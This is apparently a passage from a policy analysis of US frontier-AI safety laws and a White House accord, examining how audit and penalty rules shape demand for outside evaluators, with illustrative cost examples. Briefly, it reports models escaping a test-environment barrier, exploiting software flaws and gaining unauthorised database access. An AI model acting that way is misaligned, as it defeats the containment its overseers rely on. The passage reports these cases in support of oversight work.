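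Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promise vague. Anthropic's promise, qualified by "as appropriate," and OpenAI's, qualified by "when available and feasible," would be hard to break. A firm promise is also awkward to withdraw, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 probably makes companies less likely to drop existing promises and less likely to make new ones.

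The penalties are small relative to revenue. California's maximum is $1 million, about 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is a little over two days of that company's revenue. The earlier worked example used a $1 million penalty, and two days of delay were enough to make the test not worth buying. Total penalties would be higher if a court counted each untested model as a separate violation, a question SB 53 leaves open.

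No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and large developers also may not mislead the public about compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. A company that advertised its model as independently tested after an outsider had briefly checked one risk could violate this ban. The ban makes a superficial test less useful as advertising, but "none" is still the safest disclosure about outside testing.

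The remaining pressure to buy outside testing comes from publicity. Customers, journalists and competitors can compare the reports, and a company that reports no outside testing may have to explain why its rivals did some. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on these grounds, arguing that without the law, companies with ever more powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Frameworks must also describe how the company incorporates industry best practices, so having no outside testing will become harder to defend if such testing becomes a best practice. The strength of this pressure depends on the customers, since a bank's purchasing department might read a system card but few people using a free chatbot will.

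Evaluators lost a protection during drafting. The July version of SB 53 barred developers from using contracts to stop firms that assess catastrophic risk from reporting violations to the Attorney General. Legislators later removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, and the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that red-teamers and auditors would have no protection under them. An evaluator that has signed a non-disclosure agreement and finds that its client has broken SB 53 would have to look to other laws for protection.

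### The audit that California dropped

An earlier California bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024), would have made developers hire outside auditors to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He then convened a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report's motto was "trust but verify", and it recommended both more transparency and third-party assessment.

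Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included transparency requirements but at first left out the audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reported that Wiener had agreed to add them. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to retain an independent auditor every year and give it access to the company's records. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to judge compliance. The auditor would also have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General within 30 days.

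This was an audit of conduct and required no new model tests, but it could still have affected testing indirectly. An auditor required to list unclear passages would have had to comment on phrases like "as appropriate". To avoid the same comment every year, a company might have replaced such phrases with firmer commitments, which it would then have had to keep.

The committee defended the clause by arguing that students should not grade their own exams and that waiting for a catastrophe before requiring audits would benefit only bad actors. Its economic argument, which bears directly on evaluators, was that governments should help create markets that serve the public when ordinary economic forces do not support them. The 2030 start was meant to give auditors four years to build up their businesses.

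The objection was that the auditors did not exist yet. Commenters on the working group's draft report pointed to an immature field with no agreed standards, weak measurement science and poor access to models. These are fair criticisms of tests for dangerous capabilities, where experts disagree about what a score means. They are weaker against the clause, under which auditors would check whether a company had followed its own written rules. Auditors in other industries do this routinely, although judging whether a promised test took place in any meaningful sense requires some technical knowledge.

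The committee's use of the working group's report is also open to question. Bommasani and colleagues favour third-party evaluators because they can number in the thousands, come from varied backgrounds, and have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. They distinguish these evaluators from "second-party contractors", a category that would include an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays. A single firm auditing once a year also lacks the numbers and varied backgrounds that the report values. The report's argument supports grants, access and legal protection for researchers better than it supports compliance demand.

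The audit clause lasted about seven weeks. By the 5 September version it had been removed, the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the top penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The September analysis attributes all these changes to "opposition concerns" and gives no separate reason for dropping the audits. The best argument for dropping them is probably that it made little difference in the short run, since nobody would have had to buy an audit before 2030 and the legislature could return to the subject in the meantime.

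Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state may end up enforcing SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for frameworks, because only the Attorney General can sue, and without an auditor the office depends mainly on staff whistleblowers, reported incidents and whatever the companies publish. A company that quietly skipped a promised evaluation might never be caught.

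### How New York's audit disappeared

RAISE originally required developers to retain third-party auditors and send annual reports to the state's attorney general. Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement before the legislature passed the bill, not in the 2026 amendment that Hochul negotiated. The original print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defined the redactions a company could make to its safety protocol "or audit report". The Senate's June 2025 print, which the legislature passed, mentions only the protocol. MultiState reported that month that recent amendments had removed the audits after concerns about their cost and effectiveness.

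California's legislators seem to have missed that New York had already dropped audits from RAISE by July. That month's analysis of SB 53 called audits arguably the most significant difference between the two bills and cited the passage of RAISE as a sign of their importance. The September analysis no longer mentions audits in its comparison with RAISE.

The cost argument is unconvincing for companies of this size, even if an audit cost a million dollars or more. A better objection is that a company with a weak protocol can pass such an audit, and the public may mistake the result for a judgment of the model itself. But a stronger protocol or a broader audit would address that problem, and New York adopted neither.

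| Bill or law | Yearly outside audit | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | From 2030 | $1 million, then $10 million, for the gravest violations |
| SB 53, as enacted | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE, original print | Yes | $10 million, then $30 million |
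| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York S. 10373 (proposed 2026) | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

The last row covers an attempt to bring the audit back. Senator Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on 15 May 2026, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) followed in July with the same aim. The Senate bill was still in its first committee in late July, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026). Supporters will also have a yearly opportunity to seek changes. From January 2028, the amended RAISE Act requires the state's new enforcement office to report every year and allows it to recommend changes to the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Fees on developers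 will fund that office, so companies will pay for oversight, but the money will go to the regulator.

### What California could still do

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of how to put SB 53 into practice. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and argue that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also want a robust verification ecosystem, so that policymakers have better evidence when they write the next law. Their reasons have grown stronger since 2025, as models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

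In their account of SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies verify the companies' claims. This may not bring private evaluators any customers, because a state can verify claims with its own staff or by asking for documents. If California hired private evaluators to do this, the state would be the buyer, which would largely remove the problem of developers choosing their own examiners.

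Singer and colleagues also note that the early choice of how detailed frameworks should be could affect demand more than it seems to. If California accepts a sentence saying that the company uses third parties where appropriate, readers will learn nothing useful from the item on outside testing. If it expects the company to explain which risks call for an outside tester, at what stage and with what access, a company that answers specifically has made a commitment it can break. SB 53 does not clearly authorise the state to require this detail, so the state may have to rely on guidance and on what the best companies already publish.

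The scope of the law could also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. A lower revenue threshold would require more companies to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but they could still report using none.

### Rules about who may sell audits

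Other measures deal with the sellers of testing. In California, SB 813 concerns standards for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that check AI developers, and AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the member behind AB 1405, also chairs the committee that added audits to SB 53. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study. At the federal level, Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* provides for an office that would use licensed organisations to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, which is harder than judging whether a company followed them.

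A register or a standard doesn't bring an evaluator customers unless another rule requires companies to hire one, as Illinois's audit requirement will from 2028. Once such a rule exists, the register or standard can determine who gets the work. S. 10373 is an example of how this might work, because it combines a duty to buy with rules about sellers.

Under the New York State Senate bill, a large developer would have to hire a verifier every year to check whether it had followed its framework, whether its redactions were legitimate and whether its public statements matched the findings. The verifier would publish a summary. Until the end of 2028, the developer could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. The enforcement office would have to write accreditation rules by 1 July 2028, and from 1 January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work.

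The independence rules are looser than the EU Code's. The bill forbids making a verifier's pay depend on its findings, which OpenAI says it already never does. Until 2029, the independence test covers stakes but not income, so a firm that earned most of its income from one developer could pass. From 2029 the office could be stricter, because accreditation would also depend on how well a verifier handled conflicts of interest.

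Accreditation would also require expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. California's dropped clause had a similar rule. An accounting firm would have to hire people who understand models, while METR or Apollo Research would have to hire compliance staff, who are much easier to find. The evaluators would therefore have the advantage in hiring, but the accounting firm could cover its overheads more easily. Suppose accreditation, insurance and a compliance officer cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure). An evaluator that sold one audit would have to recover the whole amount from that client, and with perhaps five developers in the market it could not expect to sell many more. A large firm could spread much of the cost over its other business.

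The six months between the deadline for the rules and the start of compulsory accreditation would also be tight for an organisation of 20 people, and one that missed the date could not work as a verifier until it was accredited. The office could go further and bar a verifier's employees from working for frontier developers for some time after they leave. This would reduce the temptation to be lenient with a future employer, but some good candidates might refuse a job at METR if it prevented them from moving to Anthropic afterwards.

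## Illinois: a yearly independent audit from 2028

Illinois kept the yearly audit requirement that California and New York dropped. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which made Illinois the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. The Senate had passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

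Most of the Act closely follows the California and New York laws, with the same thresholds, frameworks and transparency reports, and the audit is the main addition. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it an audit "of AI models", which is misleading because the auditor examines how the developer behaved.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to retain an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to comply. An auditor hired in January 2028 will therefore have almost no conduct under an Illinois framework to check, though it can review a year of transparency reports. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first published report might not appear until 2029.

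### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act. Under that section, a large developer must:

- publish a framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework

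The auditor doesn't have to check the duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, because they are in sections the audit doesn't cover. The law firm Cooley, however, describes the audit as covering the whole Act.

The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" and must assess its internal controls in detail. The Act does not define internal controls. In ordinary auditing they are the procedures that make staff follow the rules, such as a release system that will not publish a model until a named officer has approved it. The assessment must include whether the developer has appointed senior people with the power to carry out its commitments.

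The clause does not require any new test of a model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit relatively modest because it assesses neither the model's abilities nor the adequacy of its safeguards. Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, a nonprofit that helped shape the bill, said a developer could keep every promise and still release a risky model (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law firm Akerman compares the approach to US securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them.

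The ban on misleading statements brings the auditor closer to judging a company's safety claims themselves. If a transparency report claims that a model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons, an auditor checking Section 10 has to ask whether that claim is materially false, and the company's own test results may contradict it. If the company tested very little, the auditor has to ask whether it made the claim reasonably and in good faith, which the Act permits. Cooley expects audits to go further, including by verifying that safeguards work. The Act does not clearly require that, so much will depend on what auditors come to treat as best practice. The NYU centre suggests that the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the Act, could issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

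### Who may do it, and on what terms

An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This wording favours accountants, because "generally accepted auditing standards" is the established US name for the rules on auditing financial statements. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of "employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore qualify without a permanent team of model testers, provided it has hired such people on contract. METR or Apollo Research could enter the market as subcontractors, even if they never sign an audit themselves.

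The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. Owning shares in the developer would clearly disqualify an auditor. Income from other work is harder to classify, because the Act does not define a financial interest and expressly allows fees. An evaluator that earned most of its income from testing one developer's models could argue that it may also audit that developer. The EU Code's ban on financial dependence would probably stop it from acting as an independent evaluator. The clause also lets the developer choose its auditor and replace it each year, as in the usual client-pays model.

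The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. For security, it may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and keep them confidential, and may forbid copying them, removing them or taking notes. A ban on notes would be hard to reconcile with ordinary auditing standards, which expect auditors to keep working papers that support their conclusions. The legislators seem to have expected some papers to be kept, because the Act exempts auditors' "work papers" and "notes" from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them.

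The materials an auditor receives need not include the model. An auditor could argue that it reasonably needs to try a safeguard for itself, but the developer could reply that test records are enough to check compliance.

### The report and its readers

The report must give the auditor's findings on compliance and internal controls, describe and explain any material deviation from Section 10, and include any improvements the auditor recommends. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. A reader could learn whether three accountants read documents for a week or a larger team interviewed staff for two months. The California and New York laws require nothing as informative about outside evaluators.

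Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the Emergency Management Agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

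DLA Piper notes that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer only has to keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the freedom-of-information exemption mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so legislators evidently thought the Attorney General might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

### How an audit can lead to a test: a bioweapons claim

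Evaluators could gain more from the Act indirectly. As in California, a developer's framework must cover its use of third parties, and the developer must then follow that framework. An evaluator's report is the natural evidence that it did.

A hypothetical developer releases a model in May 2028. Its framework contains four promises about biological weapons, and an auditor arrives in November to check them.

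| Promise in the framework | Evidence the auditor would want | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the model gives a novice serious help | Test records, scores and the threshold the company set beforehand | Developer |
| Have outsiders attack the safeguards before release | Contract, dated report, and an identifier for the version tested | Evaluator |
| Fix the weaknesses they find | Records of the changes and results of a second test | Developer, or the evaluator if it repeats the test |
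| Have a senior safety officer approve the release | Signed decision and the documents the officer saw | Developer |

According to the evaluator's report, its staff worked for ten days in April and got past the safeguards in 3 of 50 attempts. The developer's records show that it fixed two of the three weaknesses and then trained the model further in early May, and that nobody outside the company tested the released version. The developer nevertheless wrote in its transparency report that outside experts "confirmed" the safeguards.

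The auditor compares dates, model versions and statements without querying the model, and finds two problems. The outside test may not satisfy the second promise, because the developer changed the model after the test. The word "confirmed" may also be misleading, since the experts had found a weakness that the developer did not fix. The auditor could conclude that the developer had substantially complied apart from these deviations, and recommend a second outside test whenever the developer retrains a model late in the process.

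To avoid the same finding the next year, the developer might pay the evaluator for a short test of the final version and a letter stating exactly what the test covered. This would be compliance demand, even though the Act does not explicitly require the test. The work would be limited to one version on one date because that is the evidence the audit file lacks.

The audit also makes a broken promise easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that the outside test costs $300,000 and the penalty for skipping it is $1 million. If the Attorney General has a 5 percent chance of learning about the omission, the expected penalty is $50,000 and the developer saves money by skipping the test. If an auditor's report raises that chance to 80 percent, the expected penalty is $800,000 and buying the test is cheaper. At that 80 percent chance, skipping the test would save money only if the penalty were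 below $375,000.

A developer can avoid this by promising less in its framework. As in California, it may change the framework if it publishes a justification. It can also use vague wording, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which the NYU centre quotes from existing frameworks. Such wording leaves the auditor nothing to check. The Act does not require auditors to report passages too unclear to judge, as California's dropped clause would have, though an auditor could raise this while discussing internal controls. The indirect demand therefore depends on companies that have made firm promises and would be embarrassed to withdraw them.

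### When skipping the audit is cheaper

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The same limits apply if it doesn't follow its framework, makes a misleading statement or fails to publish a required document. Only the Attorney General can sue.

The earlier inequality favors an audit over a test before release. An audit can take place at any time of year, so it need not delay a launch and D is close to zero. A developer that skipped it would very probably be caught, because the report would be visibly missing from its website. The expected penalty is therefore close to the full fine, and a developer that cared only about the law would buy an audit if the fee and the cost of disclosure totaled less than about $1 million in the first year, or $3 million after an earlier violation. Developers with a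 reputation to protect might pay more. The limit could also be higher if a court treated the missing audit and the missing report as separate violations.

Disclosure is most damaging to companies with the most to hide. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and it advises developers to consider which documents legal privilege might protect. If a developer expects an auditor to find several breaches of its framework, each with its own fine, it might look cheaper to skip the audit and pay a single fine. The developer would have to accept the publicity, and a higher maximum fine if it did the same the next year. Developers would have less reason to skip an audit if the penalty for doing so were well above the penalty for a bad result.

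### How many buyers, and how much money

The Act will soon provide a better count of buyers than any estimate. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and the Emergency Management Agency must publish a list of those that have filed. Evaluators and accounting firms will be able to identify potential customers a year before the audits start.

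Until then, a sensible low estimate is five buyers, the number of companies MultiState named as covered by New York's law. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba easily pass the revenue test and would join them if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The computing threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing, so a dozen buyers by the end of the decade is plausible. The EU Code's chairs expected a lower threshold to cover no more than about 15 companies, which suggests a dozen is near the top of the range for the next few years.

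No one has yet sold an audit under the Act, so the fees in the following table are invented. The lowest fee would pay for a small team to review documents, and the highest would pay for a long engagement with many interviews and hired technical experts.

| Buyers | $250,000 per audit | $1 million per audit | $3 million per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.25 million | $5 million | $15 million |
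| 8 | $2 million | $8 million | $24 million |
| 12 | $3 million | $12 million | $36 million |

The money in this table goes to auditors, who would pass only part of it on to evaluators. If eight developers each pay $1 million and auditors spend 15 percent of their fees on outside technical experts, evaluators would receive $1.2 million a year. If half of the developers also commission two extra tests at $300,000 each to fill gaps in their audit files, evaluators would earn another $2.4 million, twice as much as from the audits. The total of $3.6 million would support about 12 people at $300,000 each, including salaries, computing and overheads. That would be a large contract for an organisation the size of Apollo Research, but it would not sustain the field.

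The estimate depends more on the assumption about extra tests than on the number of buyers. If every framework is vague, the $2.4 million disappears. If developers promise outside tests of every major model for each of several risks, it could be several times larger. The other states' laws would add little, because the frameworks they require are nearly the same, and an Illinois audit would give officials in California and New York most of the information a separate audit could.

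### Who backed the bill, who opposed it and who will sell

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will have to buy audits, supported the bill, and Anthropic's representatives attended the signing. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told a Senate committee that the federal government was better placed to lead on frontier safety but that the company was open to coordinated state action. After the signing, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the three state laws were helping the country towards a common baseline.

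Their support is understandable because both already publish frameworks and use outside testers, so the audit costs them little and also binds competitors that do less. Anthropic also had some influence on the terms. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information responded to concerns from Anthropic, Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the Emergency Management Agency. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028.

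The trade associations opposed the audit clause in particular. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (2026), NetChoice asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike out the audit. The Computer & Communications Industry Association objected to the same clause in its *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, said that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

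Opponents argued mainly that Illinois was requiring audits that nobody could properly carry out. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) said that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. CTA's *Letter to Senator Edly Allen on SB 315*, from the consumer technology industry, warned that companies could break the law because there were too few vendors. The NYU centre answers that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal duty will speed up the development of methods. It adds that auditors can check whether a company keeps its published commitments without agreeing on how to measure a model's danger.

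The centre has the better case on standards. The objection is stronger on supply, because the Act has no equivalent of the EU Code's search exemption. A developer that cannot find a qualified auditor is in breach, although the Attorney General could decline to sue and the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. A shortage of auditors would raise fees in Illinois, whereas in Europe a shortage may excuse developers from buying the service.

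There is little evidence about who will sell the audits. Rep. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, said that lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do them and found that "small boutique firms" and large international accounting firms could. Schweikert's account of his remarks doesn't include any firm's name. The visible selling so far is of advice to developers, with the law firm Cooley already offering to guide companies through their audits. A law firm that prepares a developer for an audit would be poorly placed to be its independent auditor, so some of the compliance budget will go to advisers who neither audit nor test anything.

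### Federal rules that could take the audit's place

A developer can comply with the Act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the Emergency Management Agency has designated as equivalent. The federal document must set requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the Act's or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois. It must also aim to address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits on terms at least as strict as the Act's. A federal rule that required only disclosure would therefore not exempt any developer from the Illinois audit.

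A developer uses this route by declaring its intention to the Agency. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as compliance with the Act, and failing to meet it counts as a violation. This could give Illinois's Attorney General the power to enforce federal guidance that no federal agency could enforce.

Switching to the equivalent federal audit might change what auditors do. That audit must cover the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and its incident reporting, while the Illinois audit covers compliance with Section 10. An auditor who had to examine the risk assessment would have more reason to check whether the tests behind it were good, and to hire someone who could judge them. That would probably help evaluators more than the state audit does.

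One possible candidate for designation is the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. If Congress passed it and the Agency designated it, accounting firms and evaluators would need a federal licence to sell audits to developers that took this route.

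Congress could also override the state laws without requiring any audit, and the equivalence clause would not protect against that. Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An agreement between companies and the White House could replace the Illinois audit only if it counted as a law, a regulation or a guidance document and required the audits.

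## The White House accord: auditors hired by agreement

Illinois developers' first audits fall due in 2028, but six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. The promise stems from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) The document has two pages, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks developers to set up:

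- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

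The companies agreed on deadlines, which the accord had not set, at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

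The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries Reuters' account of the White House statement, names no auditor for any of the six companies that signed. Five of them are the companies that MultiState expected New York's law to cover (SpaceX is now responsible for xAI), and the sixth is Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

### What the companies have not settled

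The auditor's task is unclear. Under the September text, an outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, which sounds like a periodic review. Under the December statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous observation of the models themselves. A company also has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts in January may have no finished standards to audit against. The board committee may also hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything.

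The published commitments don't set qualifications for the auditor or define "independent". The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish them or send them to the government. The only deadline for the audit is for hiring the auditor. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls must cover, and that the accord has no clear penalty for a missed date.

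A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December with a $50,000 retainer and leaving the scope for later. If all six did this, auditors would earn $300,000, compared with $6 million if each paid $1 million, the middle fee in the invented Illinois figures.

The companies may also write the standards themselves. They agreed in September to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Faisal reports that they will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum left audits and compliance assessments out of its 2025 account of outside assessment, so it has little published work on either to build on.

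### Pressure without a penalty

The accord carries no legal penalty, so L in the earlier inequality is zero, and a company will buy testing only for the other benefits, B. The obvious one is goodwill in Washington. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that officials announced no means of enforcing it. However, the accord leaves room for turning its measures into law later, and a company that broke its promise would strengthen the case for doing so.

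The timing helps a little. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and then had 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. They end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' dates. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its October meeting, so the threat of regulation is fairly distant.

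State law could also make the promise partly enforceable. If a company writes the accord's audit into its frontier AI framework, California can fine it for not carrying out the audit. The state bans on misleading statements would cover exaggerated claims about the audit.

### Compared with an audit required by law

The accord has far fewer rules than the Illinois audit about what a company must buy, but its auditors answer a better question. They assess whether the controls work, which can require a test, while an Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and published what it should.

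In July, a barrier meant to keep a model inside its test environment failed at OpenAI. To check such a barrier, an Illinois auditor could look for a signed record that engineers had reviewed the network settings before each experiment. Under the accord, that record would not be enough, because the engineers might have missed a hole. The best evidence would come from someone trying to get a model through the barrier, a service METR or Apollo Research could sell. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would even let a company hire one of them directly. But a company can also give its auditor the results of its own tests, and the accord doesn't prevent the auditor from accepting them.

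Another advantage is that the auditor reports to a board committee, which doesn't run the project under review. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who reported to the board might have given those warnings another way to reach it. Outsiders would still learn nothing from the auditor's report, whereas an Illinois developer must publish at least a redacted copy.

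The accord's supporters can fairly say that it produces audits sooner than legislation. Illinois needed a bill, months of amendments and a delay until 2028 to get its first auditors hired, while the accord may do it in three months. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. His objection is hard to answer as far as demand is concerned, because an evaluator has no reason to hire staff for a buyer that can cancel without penalty.

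### The FRONTIER Act: an audit and a licensed verifier

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make outside checks compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released in June.

The bill defines a "large frontier developer" by spending as well as revenue, so its definition differs from the one in the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company counts as large if over 36 months it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. A young laboratory with rich investors and few customers could be covered by the federal bill but not by the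 Illinois Act.

Large developers would have to hire an outsider each year to audit compliance with their frameworks. The clause closely follows the Illinois one, including the ban on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) differs in ways that matter for testing:

- The auditor checks compliance with the framework only. In the earlier bioweapons example, an auditor would still find that nobody outside had tested the released model, but would not have to examine the claim in the transparency report that experts had "confirmed" the safeguards.
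- The auditor gets access to staff and systems as well as documents.
- A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which must address the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

The power over frameworks could help evaluators most, because a federal rule could forbid vague wording such as "where appropriate" and specify which risks need an outside test. But the rule could also repeat the statute, which would change nothing.

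Very large developers would need a licensed verifier as well. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. At least every six months, it would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The under secretary could order extra assessments, such as after a serious incident or to reproduce an earlier finding.

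A verifier could subcontract parts of this work to specialists, and an evaluator such as Apollo Research might prefer that to becoming a verifier. Subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. Applicants for a licence must show that they are independent "from the artificial intelligence industry". That might be difficult for an organisation that depends on fees from developers, yet all of a verifier's clients would be developers. The bill leaves the under secretary to decide how to resolve this tension, and would require Congress's audit office, the GAO, to report each year on the state of the market and the verifiers' independence.

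The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This should bring more verifiers into the market, but it also gives them less reason to be careful. The licence rules partly make up for this. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore report every weakness it found.

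Fines can reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A developer that skipped its audit could owe $3 million after three days, as much as the most expensive audit in the Illinois estimates. Illinois caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million in total.

| | Accord | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act, audit | FRONTIER Act, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the controls work? | Did the developer comply with the Act's main duties? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
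| Starts | Hiring by 31 December 2026 | 1 January 2028 | A year after enactment | A year after the first verifier with capacity gets a licence |
| Frequency | Not fixed | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Public sees | Nothing promised | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| Maximum fine | None | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

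### Support, objections and progress

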